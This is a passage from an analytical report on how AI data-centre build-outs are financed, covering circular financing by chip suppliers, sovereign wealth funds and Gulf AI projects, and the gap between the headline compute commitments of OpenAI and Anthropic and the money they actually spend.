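If the chip maker invests $40 million, it gets that money back when the developer buys its chips. In effect, the developer gets a 40% discount in exchange for shares. The chip maker needs extra cash only if it invests more than its $70 million margin. An investment of $90 million therefore adds only $20 million to the total, although the announced figure would be $90 million.

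A discount still helps the developer, which gets $100 million of chips for $60 million. The discount costs the chip maker little if the chips would otherwise go unsold. But when chips are scarce, another customer would have paid $100 million in cash, so the chip maker gives up $40 million for shares it may not want.

Another limit is that suppliers can finance only some of a data centre's cost this way, since builders and power companies don't take part. If servers and networking make up 65% of the cost, as they do at Alphabet, a 70% margin on them equals about 46% of the total. Suppliers could use their margin on these sales to cover at most $164 billion of the $360 billion of extra equipment needed to triple OpenAI's training budget.

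Real supplier investments usually come before the purchases, so they need cash that already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic received about $126 billion from suppliers in 2026, assuming Nvidia and Google have paid what they promised up front:

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Part of the $26 billion |
| Google | — | $10 billion, and part of the $26 billion |
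| All seven buyers at Anthropic's listing | — | $26 billion |

This is a little over a third of what the two companies raised from all investors that year. The figure leaves out the $5 billion Microsoft and the $10 billion Nvidia promised Anthropic in late 2025, because the payment dates are unclear.

Nvidia could pay for its investments in AI companies out of profits. It spent $58.1 billion on their stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It reported revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, which at a 70% margin is about $81 billion of gross profit. But 93% of that revenue came from data centres, so Nvidia was largely passing on money that cloud companies had already spent on AI.

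Amazon's free cash flow was negative, so its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic had to come from reserves, asset sales or borrowing. A total that includes both Amazon's bond sales and these investments may therefore count the same dollars twice.

Nvidia could invest roughly another $80 billion a year without borrowing if it stopped buying back its own shares. Its buybacks slightly exceeded its investments over those nine months. The extra money would cover about a fifth of the equipment OpenAI would need if its budget tripled.

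### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these deals circular because the supplier invests in a developer, which then uses the money to buy from the supplier. They fear that these sales make demand look stronger than it is. Higher sales raise the supplier's share price, which makes further investments easier, and each investment raises the developer's valuation. If developers then cut back, the supplier's sales and the value of its shares in them fall together. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason.

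The industry depends heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for about half of the $2 trillion of future business under contract at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that it felt like "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

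Defenders reply that the money ultimately comes from real customers. In *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, Ojha points out that Anthropic's usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and that it had to limit customers' use of its coding tool for lack of computing. A supplier can't create that shortage by investing in Anthropic.

One test of the two arguments is whether a developer could pay its suppliers from its own sales. Anthropic could in the third quarter of 2026, when it had $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Nearly half of its first-half revenue came through cloud providers' online marketplaces, but most of that presumably came from businesses buying software there. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion over the next twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The planned increase in computing spending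 therefore depends on further sales growth or on the cash it has raised.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 fit the critics' case better. The company had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, about half of which went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, also provided about 9% of its revenue. The other 91% was real demand, but it covered only about a third of OpenAI's costs. Without money from investors, including its suppliers, OpenAI would have had to buy much less computing.

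### Lucent and Nortel

Telecom equipment makers financed their customers in a similar way during the internet boom of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies wanted networks they couldn't afford, so Lucent, Nortel and others lent them money to buy equipment. By 2000 Lucent had agreed to lend its customers about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue, and Nortel about $3 billion. Winstar, which had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

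Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over its 2001 and 2002 financial years. A fall in revenue of more than half between 2000 and 2002 hurt it far more, and it lost about $16 billion in 2001 alone. Nortel lost about $27 billion that year, mostly from writing down companies it had bought during the boom, and went bankrupt in 2009.

Today's suppliers have taken on more exposure than Lucent did, even relative to their sales. Nvidia's $58.1 billion of investments and its $105 billion Ohio guarantee together equal about 35% of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Broadcom has promised $42 billion of notes on top of its $29 billion guarantee for Anthropic's earlier chip lease. Together these equal 62% of the $115 billion that Broadcom expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year.

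But the comparison with Lucent overstates the immediate danger. Nvidia mostly buys shares with its profits, while Lucent made loans when it was short of cash. If those shares became worthless, Nvidia would take a large loss but wouldn't have to repay anyone. Buildings also back Nvidia's guarantee. Winstar and similar companies had few customers, while Anthropic has large and growing sales. Much of the fibre-optic cable from Lucent's time lay unused for years, but rents on older Nvidia chips were still rising in the third quarter of 2026.

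Broadcom's notes are closer to Lucent's loans, since Broadcom supplies equipment and is paid later. Broadcom's risk is more concentrated, because Lucent lent to many small companies, while Anthropic is on course to become Broadcom's largest customer for AI chips in 2027.

Lucent's history suggests that a fall in sales would hurt Nvidia more than bad investments would. If Nvidia's revenue halved from its current rate, the company would lose about $230 billion of sales a year, four times what it put into AI companies in those nine months. That would leave it much less profit to invest in developers, probably when they found it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

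## Sovereign wealth funds and state-backed investors

Sovereign wealth funds are state-owned investment funds that get their money from oil, budget surpluses and decades of earlier investments. Unlike chip makers, they could in principle keep investing through a slump in AI. Together they hold more than $15 trillion, according to 金融界's summary of a study by Spain's IE University, but they can invest only a small part of it in any year.

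### Where the money comes from and who decides

Gulf states finance their sovereign wealth funds with part of their oil and gas income or with shares in state companies. Kuwait and Qatar use their funds mainly to save for when oil income falls. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is also meant to build new industries at home. In Singapore, which has no oil, GIC manages government reserves and Temasek owns stakes in companies, including several that the state used to run. PIF, Mubadala (one of Abu Dhabi's funds) and Temasek also borrow by selling bonds.

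Professional managers choose the investments in Singapore, while members of the ruling families have more say in the Gulf. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs the country's Public Investment Fund (PIF). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and brother of its president, chairs MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. He also controls G42, the country's main AI firm. A few people can therefore approve a very large investment quickly, and they may do so for strategic reasons even if the expected return is modest.

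A fund's total assets say little about how fast it can spend. The table shows an invented fund with $500 billion.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented fund |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Everything the fund owns | $500 billion |
| Liquid assets | Listed shares, bonds and cash that it could sell within months | $200 billion |
| Money to invest in a year | State transfers, dividends and sales of old holdings, minus payments to the government | $25 billion |
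| AI allocation | The part of that money that goes to AI | $5 billion |

The fund puts a fifth of its new investment into AI, but this AI investment is only 1% of its assets. To invest more in AI, it would have to sell holdings faster or cut its other plans.

IE University counted $404 billion of disclosed direct investments by sovereign funds in the 18 months to December 2025, or about $269 billion a year, equal to 1.8% of their assets. About a third was related to AI, or roughly $90 billion a year. The figure leaves out undisclosed deals, and the study's editor called it the tip of the iceberg. But the study lists Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, among the recipients, so some of the $90 billion may be pledges rather than money already invested.

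Individual funds can move faster. Mubadala invested $15.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*. At that rate it would invest nearly a tenth of its assets in a year, though across all industries, not just AI.

### What the funds own

Most of the funds in the next table have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026. The total for PIF comes from *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The totals for Mubadala, Qatar, Kuwait and Singapore are rounded figures from around 2025. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Kuwait's fund and GIC don't publish their totals, so their figures are outside estimates.

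| Fund | Assets | Known AI investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | $49 billion fund; aims to manage over $100 billion | OpenAI (March 2026), Anthropic (February and May 2026), xAI (January 2026) |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | Over $300 billion | About $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024; also backs MGX |
| PIF, Saudi Arabia | $900 billion | SpaceX's listing |
| QIA, Qatar | Over $500 billion | Anthropic (2025), xAI, SpaceX's listing |
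| Kuwait Investment Authority | About $1 trillion | SpaceX's listing |
| GIC, Singapore | Over $800 billion | Anthropic (2025 and May 2026) |
| Temasek, Singapore | Over $300 billion | OpenAI (March 2026), Anthropic (May 2026) |

Announcements of these rounds rarely give each fund's contribution, and the fact that a sovereign fund led a round is weak evidence that it supplied much of the money. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round and OpenAI's $122 billion round, and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round and xAI's $20 billion round. These four rounds total $237 billion. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, so a full year's investment at that limit would have supplied about 4% of the total.

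One of Mubadala's companies bought $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. In June, 华尔街见闻 reported that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were putting billions of dollars into SpaceX's listing, but its headline gave no breakdown.

MGX's new fund is the largest pool of state-linked money meant specifically for AI. According to 金融界's *斩获490亿美元！阿布扎比MGX打造史上最大AI基金之一，加码模型与算力投资* (2026), it raised $49 billion, beating its $45 billion target, and had started investing by the time it closed. If MGX invested $10 billion a year, the fund would last about five years.

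Much of that money comes from outside investors. Abu Dhabi had never before relied on them to this extent, as Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. They include pension funds and other sovereign funds in the region, according to 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. Adding MGX's $49 billion to those funds' own AI spending would count some of the same dollars twice.

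### What a shift of a few per cent would bring

A simple way to estimate how much the funds could invest in AI is to multiply their assets by the share they might move into it. The seven funds above together hold about $4 trillion.

| Share of assets moved to AI | Seven funds, about $4 trillion | All sovereign funds, $15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 billion | $150 billion |
| 3% | $120 billion | $450 billion |
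| 5% | $200 billion | $750 billion |

Sovereign funds together have recently put about $90 billion a year into AI-related investments, or 0.6% of their assets. Moving another 1% of their assets into AI within a year would raise that year's investment to $240 billion, 2.7 times the recent rate.

The extra equipment for a tripled OpenAI training budget would cost about $360 billion, or 9% of the seven funds' assets. If lenders supplied most of the money, the equity would take less than 1% of those assets on the best loan terms worked out earlier and slightly more than 5% on the worst. Sovereign funds could therefore help the build-out most by supplying the equity that makes lenders willing to lend.

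Moving 1% of the seven funds' assets within a year looks feasible if rulers want it badly enough, but moving 3% or 5% would more plausibly take several years. Gulf funds committed $53.9 billion across all industries in the first half of 2026, according to Zawya, or about $108 billion a year. Moving 3% of the seven funds' assets in one year would require $120 billion, more than the Gulf funds' total investment at that pace.

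The $15 trillion also includes money that can't easily go to private developers. Norway's fund, the world's largest at about $2 trillion, generally may not buy unlisted shares, although it can buy Anthropic's now that the company has listed. Large funds already own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and the other technology giants. A fund that sold those to buy shares in a developer would be moving money within AI, and might push down the share prices of the companies that finance the rest of the build-out.

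### Stargate UAE

The largest state-backed project outside the United States is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the group of Emirati and American partners behind the campus, which was unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At the same price per gigawatt, the full campus would cost $150 billion.

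Neither G42 nor its partners have said how much of the $30 billion they have spent. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) described that capacity as still expected on 26 October, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) said on 17 November that it was supposed to be live by the end of the year. It is therefore safest to assume that no capacity is working in early December, though the first 200 megawatts may be close.

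War has since changed the plans. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt should go ahead with added protection, but the other four will probably be spread over several sites, some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

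Protection will add to the cost, and splitting the campus could make it less useful for training, because a very large run works best on chips that sit close together. Smaller sites can still serve customers.

### Humain

PIF set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models in Saudi Arabia. The company plans three gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to Abdel Azim (2026) in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. Hancock gives a lower target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, rising to more than six by 2034. At $38 billion per gigawatt, three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion.

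The known funding is far smaller. The state oil company, Aramco, took a 49% stake in Humain on 1 November and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing equipment and other assets. A week later Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. The loans grew out of a non-binding $1.2 billion framework from January, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), and neither side has said how much Humain has drawn. Aramco's cash and the full loans together equal less than 3% of the $114 billion, not counting PIF's earlier spending on Humain.

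The larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could serve one gigawatt. The smaller one, up to $293 million, pays for chips for only about 25 megawatts. The smaller loan works out at $11.7 billion per gigawatt, less than half of what servers and networking cost at a typical AI data centre, so Humain presumably has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

Humain's construction is also at an early stage:

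| Project | Planned size | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 gigawatts | Work has begun on the first 100 megawatts |
| Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Humain was seeking a builder in October |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | First chips due in the fourth quarter |

The details of the Oxagon site come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) is the source for the Riyadh site and puts the building contract at about $1 billion. The Nvidia expansion had no published contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer is due to use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW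 AI computing plan* (2026).

Humain doesn't publish its operating capacity. According to Hancock, all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, but *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) dates the same figure to early 2023. In either case, most of it probably serves ordinary computing, so Humain's share must be well below half a gigawatt.

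### Infrastructure partnerships abroad

Funds that want a return sooner can buy data centres in other countries. In 2024, MGX, BlackRock and Microsoft launched a partnership to raise $30 billion of equity and reach $100 billion including debt. Kuwait's fund and Temasek later joined. In October 2025 the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company, at a valuation of about $40 billion.

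Most of the money in such a purchase goes to the previous owners, so the deal adds capacity only if the sellers reinvest in new data centres or the buyers pay for expansion. The $40 billion therefore shouldn't be added to spending on chips and buildings.

### Budgets at home

The Gulf states have many other uses for their money. PIF has told its companies to rely less on state funding, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, whom Hancock quotes. Humain is preparing to list its shares by 2029 and wants to raise $2.5 billion from outside investors for a data centre fund. G42 is also looking for outside capital.

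The war has added to the pressure. Daniel Benaim, a former American official who covered the Gulf, called it an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens. In May 华尔街见闻 reported that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of American shares. Its headline suggested that the fund was short of cash, but the sale could also have been a routine portfolio change.

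Gulf companies such as Humain and MGX now compete with American developers for some of the same investors. When one of them raises money from a pension fund, the Gulf is using private capital as well as supplying its own. Estimates based on the sovereign funds' assets do not account for this.

Selling old holdings faster would help only up to a point. Much of PIF's wealth is in Saudi companies, property and unfinished projects, which would be hard to sell quickly at a good price. Funds with more listed shares, such as Kuwait's, could raise cash sooner, but would have to give up savings meant for later generations.

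### Reviews and chip licences

Foreign states also need permission for some investments. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a purchase or attach conditions if it sees a threat to national security. A full review can take 90 days, plus another 15 if the case goes to the president. Small stakes that bring no board seat and no access to technical information are usually exempt from review, so a fund that doesn't seek influence can invest about as fast as a private investor.

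Data centres in the Gulf also depend on US export rules because the most advanced chips are American. The United States agreed to supply these chips to the UAE, which agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. On 10 July 2026, the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42 will lose this exemption in 2027 unless it changes its structure. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

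Saudi Arabia doesn't have the same status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. If he is right, Humain is seeking outside money to gain access to chips as well as to make up for a shortage of cash.

A data centre takes years to pay back, so an investor has to consider whether a later government would still allow new chips. The July rule also promised a favourable review of chip applications that involve MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had earlier paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family.

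### Developers' hesitation

Some developers have been reluctant to take money from authoritarian states. When FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek Gulf investment, even though doing so would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without that capital.

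QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that autumn, and MGX co-led the company's $30 billion round the following February. The objection lasted only until Anthropic needed much larger sums. It may matter again now that Anthropic can raise money on the stock market and depends less on any single investor.

### Money tied to a place

Many state investors want data centres and jobs at home as well as a financial return. Humain is planning a venture fund of at least $10 billion. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the fund will back only companies that use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or set up a workforce in the country.

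Suppose a state fund invests $10 billion in a developer on condition that it spends $4 billion on computing in the fund's own country. The developer can spend the other $6 billion wherever chips are available soonest. The $4 billion can't pay for training until the local site has a building, power and permission to import chips. If that takes two years, only 60% of the investment can add to training before then.

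Power supply could delay the local part for longer. At full size, the UAE campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Al-Kinani reports that Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030 for its data centres.

A $50 billion training cluster draws about 1.3 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Until the Gulf sites are much larger, developers are more likely to use them to serve customers than to train models. This could still help training by freeing chips in the United States, if the developer has enough customers whose work can move abroad.

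### Direct state funding

Governments can also pay for AI without a wealth fund. China set up its third national semiconductor fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI fund in January 2025. Both invest over several years, mostly in chip makers and other suppliers rather than training runs. The United States acquired a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, using grants it had already awarded, and has lent money to power companies that supply data centres. It has been less willing to back AI developers. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips, the White House's AI adviser ruled out a federal bailout and OpenAI dropped the idea. The sums so far are small compared with the cost of tripling OpenAI's training budget, but a government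 that saw AI as a military emergency could borrow far more than any wealth fund can invest in a year.

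## Announced sums and money actually spent

A government could borrow enough for a very large AI programme, but announcing one doesn't mean the money has been spent. The same is true of private announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing. The two developers have signed for about $1.4 trillion, but they will probably spend about $80 billion on computing in 2026, less than 6% of that sum. Most of the money falls due years from now, so the gap doesn't mean that they have broken their promises.

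### Reading a headline figure

To interpret an announced sum, a reader needs to know who owes it to whom, over how many years, whether the payer can cancel, and what has to happen before payment.

A larger total can mean less spending per year if it is spread over more years. Stargate's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year. Anthropic's latest total is $900.9 billion, but the payments run until 2045 and average less than $50 billion a year.

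Anthropic's largest contracts show how much the other terms vary. The periods and yearly averages for the first three suppliers come from Sean, and the Broadcom total from Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

| Supplier | Sum | Period | Per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
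| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After a breach, or for any part that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion | — |

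Anthropic's contracts with Google and SpaceX commit it to very different amounts of spending, though their announced values are almost equal. Google's $121.3 billion is a minimum, and Anthropic has to pay the difference if it uses less computing. The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is the most Anthropic would pay. If Anthropic gave notice once SpaceX was delivering full capacity, it would owe about $9 billion for the remaining 90 days.

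Some suppliers still need outside financing for their chips and buildings, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If they can't get it, the computing capacity may arrive late or not at all, even though Anthropic could have paid for it.

Delivery can take years even when everything goes to plan. OpenAI has agreed to take up to about eight gigawatts from the Ohio campus that Nvidia is backing, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, should come online by 2028.

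### The realisation ratio

The realisation ratio measures whether a payer is keeping to its schedule:

realisation ratio = money spent by a date ÷ money due by that date

The table applies it to payments from earlier sections. The cloud companies' guidance is a forecast, so nothing was strictly due. The last row assumes the companies planned to spend evenly through the year.

| Promise | Date | Due by then | Spent by then | Realisation ratio | Share of the whole sum |
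|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's own $30 billion for OpenAI, 2025 | End of November 2025 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 100% | 25% |
| SoftBank's $30 billion for OpenAI, 2026 | End of July 2026 | $20 billion | $20 billion | 100% | 67% |
| Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI | End of July 2026 | $15 billion | $50 billion | 333% | 100% |
| Four large cloud companies' 2026 guidance, $730 billion at the midpoint | End of September 2026 | $548 billion | $515 billion | 94% | 71% |

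Dividing the money paid so far by the whole announced sum makes investors who pay on schedule look unreliable. In November 2025, SoftBank had paid a quarter of its commitment, but the rest wasn't due until the end of the year, and SoftBank paid it on time. If payments are divided by the amount due so far, the ratio can exceed 100%, as it did when Amazon sent $35 billion before OpenAI had met the conditions for it.

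The ratio varies among the cloud companies. By the same method, Alphabet had reached 88% and Meta 82%, while Amazon and Microsoft together had reached 102%. The 102% is slightly too high because Fitzgerald includes finance leases in Amazon's spending, whereas Amazon's guidance covers only cash. Spending usually rises during the year in a build-out like this one, so a ratio a little below 100% in September doesn't indicate that spending will fall short of guidance.

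A payer can also improve its ratio by promising less. Microsoft's ratio rose when it cut its guidance in October. The ratio is not useful for promises with no due date. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and the planned investment shrank to a $30 billion share purchase without Nvidia missing a payment.

### Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. They said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, and would begin investing $100 billion of it immediately. According to press reports that week, SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to contribute about $19 billion.

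Much of the work has since gone through ordinary leases and computing contracts. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle leases them and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity. AIStockWire values Oracle's Stargate contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion. OpenAI will pay as Oracle delivers the capacity, so the money has to come from OpenAI's future sales and fundraising.

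Abilene's first computers were running by September 2025. The site's first two buildings together draw a little over 200 megawatts. Crusoe planned to power the other six by mid-2026, which would bring the site to 1.2 gigawatts. In September 2025 the partners also named five more sites, which brought the plan to nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years.

A cautious range for Abilene's working capacity in late 2026 is therefore 0.2 to 1.2 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is a data centre worth $8 billion to $46 billion, or 2% to 9% of the announced $500 billion. Even a finished Abilene would account for less than half of the first $100 billion. Total spending on Stargate must be higher, because other sites are also under construction. The disputed New Mexico site alone has an $18 billion loan.

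Nobody can calculate a realisation ratio for Stargate without a payment schedule and a firm total for the money paid in. The number of gigawatts in operation is a better guide to its progress than any dollar figure.

### OpenAI's commitments

In early November 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. According to Deutscher, The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI cancelled more than half of its plans.

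Altman gave his total after OpenAI had signed cloud contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and others, and announced plans to deploy 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Some of those plans were not yet binding purchases. For example, Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent for at least ten gigawatts, which would cost about $380 billion at the usual price. If Altman counted all of that, its absence from the later figure could explain about half of the gap between the two totals.

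OpenAI has also given investors forecasts of its computing spending, and the press often reports these forecasts alongside its commitments. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes a projection to 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher figure from the same month.

| Date | Sum | What it measures |
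|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments that OpenAI was considering, over eight years |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Spending target |
| July 2026 | More than $665 billion | Commitments for chips and data centres |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Projected spending to 2030 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Spending target in a presentation to investors |
| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts, counting "up to" sums in full |

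The $665 billion and $730.4 billion figures are the closest to what OpenAI has contracted. About $690 billion of the $730.4 billion would go to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI has not filed accounts with the market regulator, and AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of its contracts, so the amount OpenAI would owe if it cancelled is unknown.

The forecasts rose by at least a quarter between February and July, while the announced commitments appeared to fall by half. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030, OpenAI will have to spend an average of $175 billion a year after 2026, about 3.5 times its planned computing budget for this year.

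OpenAI expects its own sales to pay for much of this. Stan reports that OpenAI's projected cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, had fallen to $278 billion. That is still more than twice what it received from investors in 2026, which was at most $133 billion.

### Anthropic's commitments

When Anthropic first filed its prospectus on 26 October, it left the total for its commitments blank, so journalists added up different parts of the document.

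Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, lists $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, bring the cloud total to at least $475 billion. Adding Broadcom's $161.2 billion of leases gives $636 billion, close to the $630 billion that Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found in seven contracts. The $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct is probably already in the Broadcom figure, so it shouldn't be added again.

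The notes to the accounts in Anthropic's IPO filing lead to a higher total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that they show $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June. Deals after that date added about $245 billion. The three figures sum to $832 billion, close to the rough total of $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap.

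Anthropic then supplied its own total on 2 November and raised it on 10 November.

| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, relayed by Parekh | A press count from September, before the filing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for computing in 2028 to 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud computing and equipment |
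| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total for the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All signed purchases and leases, mostly for computing |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That date can't be right for the whole sum, because Anthropic then had only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases. It probably signed most of the deals afterwards.

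The $900.9 billion figure is the best total for signed agreements. It excludes deals without a fixed price, which Radar Digital estimates at $150 billion to $175 billion. Forlini's total is lower even though it includes an estimate for such deals, so the press figures differ in both what they include and what they omit.

New deals also change the total quickly. Google's minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and its amendment, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

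The promised payments due soonest are the firmest. In the 2 November version, conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the total. They cover $4.3 billion (6%) of the $69.8 billion due within a year and about 25% of the later payments.

According to the latest schedule, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After those twelve months, its payments will average $117 billion a year through 2030, about three times what it now spends on computing. From 2031 to 2045, the average falls to about $30 billion a year.

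It is too early to calculate a realisation ratio for this schedule, since its first twelve months end in September 2027. To pay the $70.7 billion by then, Anthropic would need to spend an average of $17.7 billion a quarter, 79% more than its computing bill in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why Anthropic's cash ran ahead of its spending

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed, according to Mowshowitz. It still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and could borrow another $14.8 billion.

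Anthropic spent $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026. That figure greatly understates its investment in AI, because the company rents nearly all of its computing and records the rent as a running cost. Its computing and infrastructure bill for the same six months was $8.9 billion, 18 times as much.

Sales covered these costs. Tully reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the half-year, so Anthropic could leave most of its investors' money unspent. Anthropic reported that its November listing then raised $117.6 billion before fees. Added to September's balance, that makes about $250 billion, enough for three and a half years of payments at $70.7 billion a year.

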